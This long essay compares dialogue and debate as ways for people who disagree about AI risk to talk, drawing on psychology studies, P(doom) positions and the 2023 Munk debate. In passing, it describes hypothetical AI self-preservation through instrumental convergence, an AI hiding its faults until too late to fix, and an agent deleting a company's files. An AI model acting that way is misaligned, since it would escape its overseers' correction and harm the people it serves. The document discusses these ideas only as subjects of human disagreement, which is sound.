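# Discussion or debate: how people who disagree about AI risk can best talk to each other

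## What distinguishes a discussion aimed at understanding from a debate about AI risk?

Some people who study artificial intelligence (AI) think it has a real chance of killing everyone or permanently ending civilisation. Others, often with the same training, put that chance close to zero. They have argued about it for years in papers, on podcasts and on stages, and they remain far apart. People often complain that the two sides talk past each other, and suggest that they stop trying to win and first try to understand each other. Psychologists and philosophers have studied both conversations aimed at winning and conversations aimed at understanding, though mostly on subjects other than AI.

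### Debate and dialogue

In a debate, each side tries to show the other side or an audience that it is right, while in a dialogue each side tries to understand the other and be understood. Jane Risen, a behavioural scientist at the University of Chicago, distinguishes the two by these goals in Chicago Booth's *An Argument for Less Debate*, and *Dialogue vs. Debate* (Wald, Apalkova and colleagues, 2021) uses nearly the same definitions in its experiments. Two people trying to persuade each other have conflicting goals, since one succeeds only if the other gives way, whereas two people trying to understand each other can both succeed.

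Debaters also tend to assume that if one of them is more right, the other must be more wrong, as Risen told Chicago Booth Review, while people in a dialogue allow that both views may have some truth in them. The debaters' assumption fits the question of whether AI will wipe out humanity, because one answer must be wrong. It fits much less well with the dozens of smaller questions underlying that one, where a person can be right about how fast AI will improve but wrong about what would follow.

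A debater listens for flaws and rebuts them, while someone in a dialogue asks questions and checks their understanding, typically by paraphrasing ("you think the danger comes from later systems, not these ones; is that right?"). How people treat their assumptions also matters for AI. Ohio State University's *Debate vs. Dialogue*, a side-by-side list for teaching, describes debaters as defending their assumptions as truth and people in a dialogue as bringing theirs into the open so that everyone can re-examine them.

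Real conversations mix discussion and debate. Risen's group measures the tendencies to debate and to dialogue separately, because they can rise and fall together. For example, a person can ask a sincere question and then attack the answer. Risen also defines debate by the wish to win over the opponent, and says the research has not yet adequately addressed onlookers. Much public argument about AI risk is aimed at onlookers, and a speaker with no hope of persuading the opponent may still persuade them.

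Whether people end up in a discussion or a debate depends partly on what an organiser tells them the exchange is for, or what they assume it is for, and on how the question is worded. For example, "What would have to happen for AI to cause a catastrophe?" gives both sides something to work on, whereas "Is AI an existential threat?" is a yes-or-no question.

Essential Partners, an organisation that promotes dialogue, calls debate "necessary and good" but warns that it can sharpen a conflict. Risen objects mainly to debating too early, because people who don't yet know each other's positions end up attacking straw men.

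### Walton's longer list

"Debate or dialogue" is a simplification. In *Informal Logic*, the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton distinguishes six basic types of exchange by what starts them and what the parties want. He calls all of them "dialogues", even the quarrel, so he uses the word much more broadly than Risen does. The illustrative cases in the last column are not Walton's.

| Type | What starts it | What each party wants | A possible case in the dispute over AI |
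|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | A conflict of opinions | To persuade the other | Two researchers argue over whether advanced AI would resist shutdown |
| Inquiry | A need for proof | To find and verify evidence | Engineers investigate why an AI agent deleted a company's files |
| Deliberation | A practical choice | To coordinate goals and actions | Officials weigh a pause in training larger models |
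| Negotiation | A conflict of interests | To get what it most wants | Two governments bargain over limits on computing power |
| Information-seeking | A lack of information | To get information or give it | A senator asks a laboratory's staff what they believe |
| Quarrel | A personal conflict | To hit out at the opponent | Strangers online call each other names |

The table has no separate row for formal debate, which is held before judges or a voting audience. Walton ranks it above the quarrel but still criticizes it, because the purpose is to impress whoever decides the outcome, and a fallacy or a personal attack can help do that. Winning a debate is therefore weak evidence of having the better argument.

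Persuasion in Walton's sense is far more demanding. In *How the Context of Dialogue of an Argument Influences Its Evaluation*, Walton says that one person rationally persuades another of a claim if the other did not accept it before, the first presents an argument for it, the other accepts every premise, and the argument is valid by criteria set at the start. So even someone who only wants to win the other person over honestly has to understand some of what that person already believes. For example, an argument that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) would fight for its own survival will fail by this standard with a listener who thinks AI systems are tools without goals. The persuader would first have to find out that the listener doesn't accept the premise that AI would have goals, and then argue for it.

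Risen's dialogue has no row in the table either. The closest fit is information-seeking in both directions, with each person trying to learn the other's reasons. Walton does, however, give persuasion the joint goal of resolving or clarifying the issue. On that view, an argument has not failed if it changes neither person's mind but makes it clearer to both where they differ.

Trouble comes when people shift from one type of dialogue to another without noticing. Walton's example of a harmful shift is a negotiation between a union and management that turns into a quarrel. Other shifts help, as when two people deciding how to hang a picture stop to bargain over who fetches the hammer. In the dispute over AI, the shift to watch for is probably from inquiry to deliberation. Two people start by estimating how likely a catastrophe is, and soon they are arguing about whether governments should stop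 the research. Each then has a reason to give an estimate that supports their position on a ban.

### What people disagree about

P(doom) is the informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. The term is less precise than it sounds. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people who give a P(doom) mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. People also differ over what period the figure covers and whether it assumes that superintelligence is built. Someone who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of superintelligence this century, a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe if it arrives, and no risk otherwise could honestly report a P(doom) of 20 per cent if they assume superintelligence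 is built, or 10 per cent if they don't.

In September 2026 these numbers reached a very large public. Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a post accusing AI firms of "gambling with our lives". The post passed 150 million views, according to Constantin's *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team (alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend), backed Coxon and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), 10 percent can be shorthand inside a laboratory for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but people outside heard it as they would hear an aircraft maker's head of safety giving one-in-ten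 odds of disaster.

The main positions in 2026 can't be neatly ranked from low to high estimates of risk. At one extreme, Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has put P(doom) at 99.99 per cent. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analyses podcast interviews in which he compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He says it would require software that stays free of bugs for a century or more, with no second chance.

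Hubinger belongs to a larger group who think catastrophe is a serious possibility but far from certain. TechSpot reports that Hubinger rates the risk from current models as low. Hubinger worries about superintelligence that arises when AI improves itself. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work helped found the field, puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent, but says anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess". Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that September, prefers to make a conditional prediction, that people will permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it without more robust alignment.

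Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers AI doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". As Koçak and colleagues reconstruct his reasoning, he thinks that developers will improve AI step by step, that countermeasures have always followed breakthroughs, and that new methods spread too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

People with a low P(doom) can still have high expectations of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is transformative but "normal", like electricity and the internet, and reject the picture of it as something like a separate species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan hold that the pace of change will depend more on people and organisations than on what AI can do. They want the defence against AI's risks to centre on societal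 resilience, with alignment as only one part of it.

Some critics go further and reject the terms of the question. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), trace the whole discussion of superintelligence to 1990s science fiction and call its survival a scandal. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, denies that the term refers to any coherent set of technologies. If Bender is right, the question of how likely "AI" is to kill everyone is itself confused.

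Research on this dispute also includes superforecasters, who are generalist forecasters with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. They aren't a camp, but they have given much lower probabilities of AI catastrophe than specialists in the field have. How far their short-term record carries over to predictions about human extinction is open to argument.

### Four measures of a good exchange

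Suppose a specialist and a superforecaster sit down together. There are at least four things one might hope for.

Understanding is the easiest to test. Each person can state the other's view, or predict the other's answers to a list of questions, and the other person can mark the result.

Convergence is a narrowing of the gap between two people's beliefs, but whether the gap has narrowed can depend on how it is measured. Suppose one person starts by putting the risk at 20 per cent and the other at 1 per cent, and they finish at 15 and 0.5. The difference has shrunk from 19 to 14.5 percentage points, but the ratio has grown from 20:1 to 30:1. Both descriptions are correct, so a researcher could call the meeting a success or a failure depending on which one they used.

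Accuracy means getting closer to the truth. It can hardly be measured for forecasts of extinction, because no one would be left to check them if extinction happened. Researchers instead measure accuracy on tasks with known answers or on forecasts about the next few years. Convergence doesn't show that people have become more accurate, because two people can agree on the wrong number.

Persuasion is movement towards a speaker's view. A speaker can persuade the audience while neither speaker's own view changes, so the two speakers do not converge. If the speakers meet in the middle, they have converged without either of them winning.

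Two people can come to understand each other's views on AI risk and still disagree, as an invented conversation shows. Ines puts P(doom) at 20 per cent and Piotr puts it at 1 per cent. Piotr has assumed that Ines is afraid of today's chatbots, and asks whether that is right. Ines instead fears systems that do AI research better than people can, and counts a permanent loss of control as doom even if nobody dies. Piotr repeats this but forgets the part about control, and Ines corrects the summary. Piotr would still say 1 per cent on that definition. Ines, who had assumed that Piotr thinks AI is a fad, then asks about Piotr's view and learns that Piotr expects AI to change most jobs within twenty years. Piotr's estimate is low because Piotr believes dangerous failures would first appear in small ways, while people could still switch the system off and repair it. Ines repeats this and Piotr accepts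 the summary.

Either of them could now write the other's case for a newspaper, but Ines still says 20 and Piotr still says 1. Ines thinks a capable enough system would hide its faults until it was too late to fix them. Piotr understands this view but doesn't believe it.

### The claim to test

The hopeful view combines two claims, that disagreement about AI risk persists because people misunderstand each other and that dialogue would correct the misunderstanding. Either claim could be wrong even if the other is right. People might misunderstand each other badly and still disagree after clearing that up, or misunderstanding might be the real cause but an hour of careful listening might not be enough to correct it.

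The diagnosis seems plausible. Julia Minson of the Harvard Kennedy School, who studies disagreement, told Harvard Magazine that people overestimate how much the other side disagrees with them. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* to address misreadings of their first essay, including the idea that "normal" meant mundane. They remark there on how hard it is to understand one worldview while committed to another.

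For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a survey to 1,090 people with a background in machine learning or AI safety and got 111 responses. Respondents' beliefs fell into two clusters, in which AI was seen as either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with the ideas behind the concern. One of these ideas is "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying in operation. Of the whole sample, 63 per cent had never heard of it or knew only the name.

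That fits the diagnosis, but it would also fit if people worried first and read afterwards. Only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship. The most concerned respondents had gaps too, as they knew slightly less about practical machine learning. The camps also overlapped more than the clusters suggest, since 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are overstated, which means at least about a fifth agreed with both.

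Koçak and colleagues, who also began with the impression that the experts talk past each other, compared the reasoning of guests on one podcast. They traced the split over existential risk mainly to different forecasts and different beliefs about cause and effect. Clearing up misunderstandings would not remove these differences.

If people disagree about AI risk mainly because they misunderstand each other, those who learn to state each other's case should come to disagree less, and the pairs who understand each other best should disagree least. Neither prediction will hold if Ines and Piotr are typical.

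## What changes when people are told to understand each other instead of to win?

Ines and Piotr, the invented pair, already wanted to understand each other. Most people in a serious disagreement don't start that way, so anyone who wants a dialogue has to ask for one, usually in a sentence or two beforehand. Psychologists have tested whether this request makes a difference by pairing people who disagree, telling some pairs to win and others to learn, and comparing the results. The topics include hiring, abortion, gun rights and vaccines, but not AI.

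### Pooling what each person knows

Risen's group tested the two goals on a task with a right answer. Pairs had to agree on which job candidate to hire, but the two people had somewhat different information and weren't told so. Psychologists call this a hidden profile task. Suppose one candidate has four strengths that both people know about, while a better candidate has six and each person knows a different three. Both people will start out preferring the weaker candidate, and they will hire that candidate unless each mentions the strengths the other doesn't know about.

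Wald and colleagues asked some pairs to understand each other's opinions (dialogue), asked others to convince each other (debate), and gave a control group no instructions. The dialogue pairs shared more information and made better hiring decisions than the debate pairs, and the researchers credit the sharing for the better decisions. That makes sense, since a person arguing for one candidate has little reason to bring up the strengths of the other. But this comparison alone doesn't settle whether dialogue helped or debate did harm. If debate did the harm, an organiser could get most of the benefit by not asking people to debate.

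In a speech published by Chicago Booth, Risen said that when pairs talked by online chat, those told to have a dialogue were more satisfied, felt more included and understood their partner's view more accurately than those told to debate. The debaters did not persuade each other, and if anything, people changed their opinions more after a dialogue.

Risen is cautious about that last result, and shifts on an opinion scale are hard to interpret anyway. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who moves from 7 to 4 after talking to a chatbot may have reconsidered, but may also be tired or deferring to a partner who sounds authoritative. Politeness could have the same effect in a friendly chat between two people.

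All these findings are preliminary. Neither the speech nor the text of the 2021 poster gives a sample size, and a curriculum vitae from July 2024 (Wald, 2024) still lists both papers on dialogue and debate as works in progress. The direction of the effects is plausible, but their size is unknown.

### What tips people into debate

Risen's group also ran five studies on what people do when nobody gives them instructions. Participants imagined a disagreement or recalled a real one, and said how they would approach it. They leaned towards debate when the disagreement was large, when they felt certain, and when the topic was moral or mattered to them personally. They leaned towards dialogue when the other person seemed to want to learn, when they cared what that person thought of them, and when the two belonged to the same group.

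Specialists on opposite sides of the argument about AI risk meet nearly every condition for a debate. Their views are far apart, they are often certain, they think lives are at stake, and many have built careers on the question.

Wald and colleagues found that a sense of shared goals and values statistically accounted for the tendency towards dialogue but not the tendency towards debate. This fits with Risen's practice of measuring the two separately. Reminding Ines and Piotr that they both want humanity to survive might therefore get them to ask more questions without making either less keen to argue. However, the findings come from reports about imagined and remembered conversations, and people may behave differently in live ones.

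People also copy the goal they think their partner has. On Chicago Booth Review's podcast, Risen advises saying outright that neither person is likely to convince the other today, and suggesting that they put persuasion aside for now. Some people avoid the conversation altogether because they expect it to go badly. *Misplaced Divides?* (Wald, Kardas and Epley, 2024) reports three experiments with 1,264 American adults, which found that talking politics with a stranger who disagreed went better than people had expected.

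### Does trying to learn weaken belief in a right answer?

Dialogue could have a drawback for anyone who cares about accurate forecasts, because people who argue to learn may come to doubt that the question has a right answer. Fisher, Knobe and colleagues examined this possibility in *The influence of social interaction on intuitions of objectivity and subjectivity*.

The researchers recruited 130 people online and matched them with partners who held opposing views on subjects such as abortion and same-sex marriage. Each pair had three four-minute typed exchanges. Some participants read that the exchange was highly competitive and their task was to "outperform the other person". Others read that it was highly cooperative and they should "learn as much as you can from the other person". After each exchange, all participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that, given that people hold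 opposite views, at least one side must be wrong.

The instructions changed the tone a good deal. *The Tribalism of Truth* (Fisher et al., 2018), an article in *Scientific American*, includes some of the transcripts. One competitor answers an argument about a foetus's heartbeat by saying that abortion is the law of the land. In a cooperative pair, a supporter of abortion rights tells an opponent, "I can absolutely see that point", and then explains where they still differ.

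The ratings differed too. People who had argued to win averaged 4.24, and people who had argued to learn averaged 3.39. Another 100 people rated the same topics without talking to anyone and averaged 4.44, which is statistically indistinguishable from the competitors' average. So the difference seems to come from trying to learn, which shifted people from their usual view of truth, rather than from competing.

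In the follow-up experiments, participants wrote out their position for an exchange they expected to be competitive or cooperative, then gave their rating without ever talking to anyone.

| What participants did | Participants | Average when aiming to learn | Average when aiming to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued in a live chat | 130 | 3.39 | 4.24 |
| Wrote for an exchange that never took place | 213 | 4.33 | 4.76 |
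| Wrote for such an exchange, then said whether the question has an objectively true answer | 250 | 4.85 | 5.33 |
| Wrote for such an exchange, with a promise that ratings would be anonymous | 250 | 4.08 | 4.65 |

The gap was half a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much people's answers vary) in the live chats and about a third of one in the written versions. The direct question about objective truth matters because someone in a cooperative mood might be too polite to call anybody "wrong". The promise of anonymity was meant to reduce the temptation to please the experimenter, and none of those participants guessed what the study was about.

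The instructions did not noticeably change what people thought about the topics themselves. Among the 213 people, those aiming to learn were about as confident in their own position as those aiming to win (6.09 versus 6.02 out of 7).

It is unclear whether any of this carries over to forecasts. Fisher and colleagues deliberately chose questions in a grey area, mostly about what society should allow, and contrasted them with plain matters of fact such as how many restaurants there are on a street. Whether AI will have killed everyone by 2100 has an answer that is true regardless of what anyone thinks, while whether abortion should be legal may not. People may be less likely to forget that such an answer exists when they discuss AI risk.

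If the effect does carry over, it's a problem for dialogue about AI risk. Two people who decide that estimates of 20 per cent and 1 per cent are both valid perspectives have no reason to look for the mistake. They would part on good terms, but each would be as confident as before and less curious about who is right.

There are reasons not to make too much of this. The people aiming to learn still averaged 4.85 on the direct question, above the midpoint of the scale, so on the whole they leaned towards there being a true answer. The statement that one side must be wrong also fits P(doom) poorly, because two people with different information can reasonably hold different probabilities, and a single outcome would not refute either. Someone who agrees less with the statement after a good conversation about P(doom) may just be thinking more carefully about what a probability is.

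A small study suggests another charitable reading. Zavala and Kuhn had 60 undergraduates write for an hour, and some of them had to construct a dialogue between opposing views. PsyPost reports that those students came to see knowledge less as fact and more as something to scrutinise against alternatives and evidence. That would help forecasters, who should question their own answers while still believing that a right answer exists. But Fisher's group still found the gap when they asked one set of participants directly whether an objective truth exists, so healthy caution can't be the whole explanation.

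An organiser might avoid the problem by asking people to learn from each other while reminding them that some of their predictions will turn out to be wrong. None of these experiments tested that combination.

### Wording that shows someone is listening

Telling people to understand each other gives them a goal, but their partners see only the words they use. Yeomans, Minson and colleagues (2020) focus on those words in *Conversational receptiveness*, which defines receptiveness as using language to show that one is willing to engage thoughtfully with opposing views. They built an algorithm that recognises such language and used it to write a "receptiveness recipe" that people can follow.

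Minson (2023) describes the approach for general readers in four steps, which amount to hedging claims, emphasising agreement, acknowledging the other person's view and putting things in positive terms. Following these steps, Piotr might tell Ines, "I think we'd probably catch a system that was hiding its faults. We both want people to be able to switch these things off, and I understand that you expect the dangerous ones to be good at hiding. I'd find it easier to believe if we saw an early case." He could express the same opinion bluntly by saying, "There's no evidence for that."

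Minson concentrates on words because a partner can't see curiosity. In AACSB's *Constructive Disagreement* (2025), a video for business educators, Minson recommends expressing curiosity in plain sentences such as "I'd like to hear where you're coming from", because words are less ambiguous than body language.

People are poor judges of how receptive they sound. Yeomans and colleagues had government executives discuss contentious policies, and those whom an algorithm and their partners rated as more receptive were also seen as better teammates, advisers and representatives of their workplace. The executives' ratings of their own receptiveness were not linked to these judgments. Simply telling people to sound more receptive doesn't fix this. According to Minson's slides for the Harvard Kennedy School, people given that instruction fall back on politeness and formality instead of engaging with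 what the other person said.

The same work covers arguments between Wikipedia editors over the text of articles. Editors who wrote more receptively were less likely to be personally attacked by those who disagreed with them. This is a correlation, and editors who write this way may be easier to get along with for other reasons. In a more direct test of the recipe, readers saw writers who followed it as better partners for future work, and Yeomans and colleagues report that readers also found their messages more persuasive.

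People can call a message persuasive without changing their minds. Luo (2023) studied conversations about COVID-19 vaccines. People trained in receptiveness were as persuasive as people told to be as persuasive as possible, and partners were more interested in hearing the trained people's views on other topics. Willingness to discuss vaccines rose by 50 per cent among people who were trained and learned that their partner had been too.

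Yet Minson's team was never able to show that receptiveness led more people to get vaccinated. "Nobody's casually vaccine-hesitant," Minson told Civic Science Fellows, adding that a few minutes with a stranger online were unlikely to change such a view. Minson hopes that a good conversation leads to another, and that persuasion may come later. That's reasonable, but the experiment was too short to test it. People who have spent ten years working on AI risk presumably don't hold their views casually either.

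A trial from August 2026 distinguishes goodwill from persuasion more clearly. According to Silicon Canals, Hwangpo and colleagues asked 558 American adults whether schools should have to teach climate change, then showed each one a post by a fictional teacher who took the opposite view. In one version, the teacher only argued for that view. In another, the teacher first praised the reader's likely intentions, and in a third, the teacher first described the reader's likely arguments and called them valid.

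Readers who saw their own arguments laid out rated the teacher 1.12 standard deviations higher on taking their perspective than readers of the plain argument did. Praising readers' intentions raised that rating by only 0.45 standard deviations. Laying out readers' arguments also had about twice the effect of praise on how similar the teacher seemed, how good a relationship readers expected to have with the teacher, and how fair they found the post. Silicon Canals notes that the fairness result partly follows from the design, because a post that includes the reader's arguments contains more of the reader's side.

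Opinions also moved towards the teacher's view, by 0.80 points on a ten-point scale, but they moved in the plain version too, and neither opening added a detectable amount. The data are still consistent with a small extra effect, of up to about a third of a standard deviation for the version that laid out the arguments.

If the result holds for AI, Piotr would do better to acknowledge that hidden faults are a serious worry than to assure Ines that everyone admires people who care about humanity. Ines would probably think better of him for it but still say 20 per cent.

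### How the change might come about

The best-supported mechanism is that someone who wants to understand asks questions, the partner answers, and a fact that only one of them had is now available to both. Risen's group measured information sharing in the hiring task and linked it to better decisions. The role of questions is more of an inference. Risen describes asking them as typical of dialogue, but the reported results concern how much information people shared, not how many questions they asked.

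Feeling heard is another possible explanation. *Listening to understand* (2023), a set of experiments on disagreement, proposes that when a listener shows attention, understanding and good intentions, the speaker feels more comfortable and connected, then thinks about the issue less defensively, and ends up with a less extreme attitude. The researchers varied how well the partner listened, measured the steps in between and found the pattern they had predicted. This is good evidence that listening matters, but weaker evidence for the steps in between, because the researchers controlled only the listening.

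The readers in the 2026 experiment felt much better understood, but this hardly changed their opinions. One difference from the other experiment is that they never got to speak. People may notice the weak points in a view when they have to explain it aloud to an attentive listener, which readers of a considerate post don't have to do. This could explain why the results differed, though neither experiment was designed to test it.

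The most familiar explanation is that people defend their standing. Conceding a point under attack is embarrassing, so the listener prepares a rebuttal while the other person speaks. Fisher's group did not measure how threatened people felt, and the results Risen has reported do not include it either, so this explanation of the framing experiments remains a guess. Minson doubts that fear is the main problem, and told Nancy Gibbs in a conversation for the Harvard Kennedy School that opposing views irritate people more than they frighten them. Minson called it "comforting and self-serving" to believe that opponents stay away because they dread one's good arguments. In Minson's account, disagreements go wrong when people conclude that no reasonable, well-informed and moral person could hold the other view.

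Debaters may also persuade themselves. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele studied real debating competitions, which assign sides at random, so the debaters could not simply choose the side they liked. *Replicating Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (AER 2022)* (Brunetti, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) summarises the original finding that arguing for a motion made debaters believe in it more and made them more likely to believe factual statements that supported it. Fisher's competitors, by contrast, were no more confident than the cooperative group. But they were defending views they already held at about 6 out of 7, which left them little room to become surer.

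Self-persuasion about facts would be especially harmful in arguments over AI risk, which depend heavily on factual guesses about how systems will behave. A researcher who regularly argues one side in public may come to believe it more strongly without learning anything new.

In a further experiment with 199 people, Fisher and colleagues tested whether trying to learn has its effect because it makes people think more about the opponent's point of view. They asked some participants to answer questions as their opponent would and promised a bonus for matching the opponent's real answers. These participants answered differently from those who spoke for themselves, but believed about as strongly that one side must be wrong (4.48 against 4.47). Working out what the other side thinks is evidently not the same as wanting to learn from them, although these participants only guessed at the other side's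 views without hearing them from anyone.

### From strangers in a chat room to experts on AI

The participants in most of these experiments were anonymous, had only a few minutes, and would never meet again, so nobody they knew would find out if they gave way. But when a researcher's estimate of P(doom) has appeared in papers and newspapers, many people could find out if that researcher gave way. Fisher and colleagues mention earlier, unpublished work in which arguing in private put people in a frame of mind to learn, while arguing in public put them in a frame of mind to win. Telling experts to understand each other therefore probably has the best chance of working when they talk in private and the worst when they talk in public.

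The hiring task also made it easier for dialogue to succeed. The experimenters split the information so that each person held something the other needed, and the right answer was obvious once the pair had pooled it. Two AI researchers who have read the same papers have less to pool, although the gaps that Field's survey found in what each camp knew suggest they have something. But even after telling each other everything they know, they may still be unable to tell who is right about systems that nobody has built yet.

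Short chats could also make dialogue look weaker than it is. Risen became interested in the subject at Seeds of Peace, a three-week summer camp for teenagers from regions in conflict, with almost two hours of dialogue a day. Campers usually made friends with people of their own nationality, but within a dialogue group, a Jewish Israeli was more likely to become close to a Palestinian than to another Jewish Israeli. Sharing a bunk removed the preference for one's own side but did not reverse it. Risen feels "quite sure" that two hours of daily debate would not have produced the same friendships, but no campers debated, so this is untested. Friendship is also not something forecasters are trying to improve.

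Some participants in this research were strangers in chat rooms. The government executives and the Wikipedia editors were the closest to experts, because they argued about matters they dealt with in earnest, and the editors did so in writing that others could read. But neither group had to forecast anything.

Researchers could apply some of these methods to AI experts. In *Debate and Dialogue* (2024), a University of Chicago thesis, raters who read the text remark by remark could reliably tell debate-like from dialogue-like speech. Researchers could use the same method to score the many published transcripts of experts arguing about AI. Such a study would have the right people and the right topic, but it would lose random assignment, because the experts would have chosen whether to argue or to listen.

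## What happened when AI risk was argued on a debate stage?

On 22 June 2023, four AI researchers argued before a ticketed audience in Toronto about whether AI threatens humanity's survival. The event was part of the Munk Debates, which a Canadian foundation has run since 2008, and it is still one of the best-known public debates on AI risk. It strongly favoured debate over dialogue, because the speakers had firm views on a matter of life and death and the audience voted on who had won.

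The motion was "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, argued for it alongside Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who had helped lead a public call to pause AI development. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued against it with Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute. Von Wendt (2023) reports in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* that each speaker had six minutes to open and a short rebuttal, and that all four then talked freely for about 40 minutes before closing statements.

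The most detailed accounts of the evening come from people who agreed with the motion, including Von Wendt. The opponents' case is also available in their own words, because the moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, interviewed all four speakers for the Canadian outlet The Hub just before they went on stage.

LeCun told Griffiths that AI safety is an engineering problem, and that asking for a solution now is like asking for safe turbojets in 1930. He said people won't give smarter systems any desire to dominate. Mitchell said that today's systems have no desires, and that a society's many layers of institutions and technology protect it from sudden shocks. On the other side, Bengio argued that a system with almost any goal would try to preserve itself and control its surroundings, an idea called instrumental convergence. Tegmark added that companies and armies that hand decisions to AI will outcompete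 those that don't, until people no longer control much.

### Who won the vote?

Before the debate, 67 per cent of the audience supported the motion and 33 per cent opposed it. When asked, 92 per cent said they might change their minds, a figure Griffiths called extraordinary.

Von Wendt writes that the voting system apparently broke down at the end, and the organisers asked people to vote later by email. Support was 61 per cent in an early count and 64 per cent in the final one. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives the official result as a 3-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell, while Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* reported a gain of 4 points. Rounding could explain the difference, because a fall from 67.4 to 63.5 is almost 4 points, but 3 if both figures are rounded first.

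A week later Munk Debates (2023) announced that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions, but anywhere from 3 to 69 per cent could have switched. Three points is the difference between the share of the audience that stopped supporting the motion and the share that started supporting it. Both shares could have been much larger, and the upper limit of 69 per cent would be reached if everyone on one side had switched.

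The swing is also a poor measure of who was more persuasive, because the larger side has more people to lose. If a tenth of each side had switched, the motion would have lost 6.7 points and gained 3.3, so support would have fallen to 63.6 per cent even though both sides persuaded equally well. Whenever the same share of each side switches, and that share is less than half, support moves towards 50 per cent. Bengio and Tegmark started ahead by 67 to 33, so to keep the same level of support they had to convert about twice as large a share of their opponents as they lost of their own supporters.

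The audience's votes could therefore have shifted in several quite different ways to produce the official result. The percentages in this table are invented, but each row starts at 67 per cent and ends at 64.

| What might have happened | Supporters who switched | Opponents who switched | Share of the audience that switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only LeCun and Mitchell persuaded anyone | 4.5% | 0% | 3% |
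| Both teams persuaded equally well | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Bengio and Tegmark persuaded better | 20% | 32% | 24% |
| Nobody switched, but 57% of opponents and only 50% of supporters answered the email | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Support would also have dropped to 63.6 per cent if a fifth of the voters had carelessly picked an answer at random the second time.

A yes-or-no vote also doesn't record changes of opinion that leave a person's vote the same. A commenter under Von Wendt's post thought LeCun and Mitchell had the best points, but still moved towards Bengio because the commenter already knew and agreed with everything they said. Someone whose P(doom) fell from 60 per cent to 5 during the evening might have voted for the motion both before and after the debate.

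The vote is reasonable evidence that the debate produced no large shift towards the motion, but only weak evidence of a small shift away from it. Von Wendt thinks the real shift away may have been larger, because a show of hands among the people seated behind the stage was almost even, but those people may not have been typical. The official swing was also small for the Munk Debates, where the median was 6 points across the 33 debates with a recorded result up to November 2026. The organiser could have learned much more by linking each person's two votes and asking for a probability as well as a yes or no.

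Researchers who study debates often use the same kind of vote. In *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates*, Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2016) analysed 108 debates from the American series Intelligence Squared. They found that the winners took up more of the points their opponents introduced during the discussion, usually to challenge them. They argue that comparing votes before and after a debate separates the effect of the conversation from the audience's prior leaning. The arithmetic above suggests that it does this only partly, unless the audience starts evenly divided.

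Intelligence Squared does let people vote "undecided", which helps because both sides can then gain. In a debate about whether millennials stand a chance, one team gained 20 points and the other 5. *Winning on the Merits* (2017) counts 60 wins for the side supporting the motion in 118 debates from the series, so arguing for the motion seems to give no advantage in itself. To test whether majorities tend to lose ground, someone would have to compare the sides that started ahead with those that started behind.

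### Five ways of talking past each other

A few days after the Toronto debate, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes published a list of five ways he thought the two sides had talked past each other. Byrnes firmly supports the motion and puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within 50 years above 10 per cent. But some of his complaints were about his own side, and he assumed that all four speakers mostly meant what they said.

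The debaters disagreed about whether to count future safety work when judging the threat from AI. LeCun argued that there was no existential threat, because people will make AI safe. Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to acknowledge the threat so that they would do that work. Byrnes compares this to fire in a city. An outside observer may say that fires rarely spread, while the fire chief, whose work keeps them from spreading, thinks about that danger all day.

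The word "poses" in the motion left room for this confusion. Suppose two people agree that AI would have a 30 per cent chance of wiping out humanity if nobody worked on safety, and a 1 per cent chance given the work they expect. They could still vote differently if one was thinking of the 30 per cent and the other of the 1 per cent. Byrnes doesn't consider this a major source of confusion, and he's probably right, because LeCun's disagreement wasn't only about wording. LeCun told The Hub that dangerous machines won't sell, and that if AI can't be made safe, "we're just not going to build it". He gave nuclear-powered cars as a precedent. Bengio and Tegmark don't share that faith in the market, and Tegmark thinks commercial pressure has already overridden the obvious precautions.

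The motion specified neither a date nor a type of AI, but the speakers and the moderator spent much of their time on how soon superhuman AI would arrive and whether large language models (the technology behind ChatGPT) would lead to it. As Byrnes understood them, Bengio and Tegmark thought it might take 5 to 20 years and saw language models as evidence for this. LeCun thought human-level AI might come that soon, but through different methods. Mitchell did not expect it in the foreseeable future.

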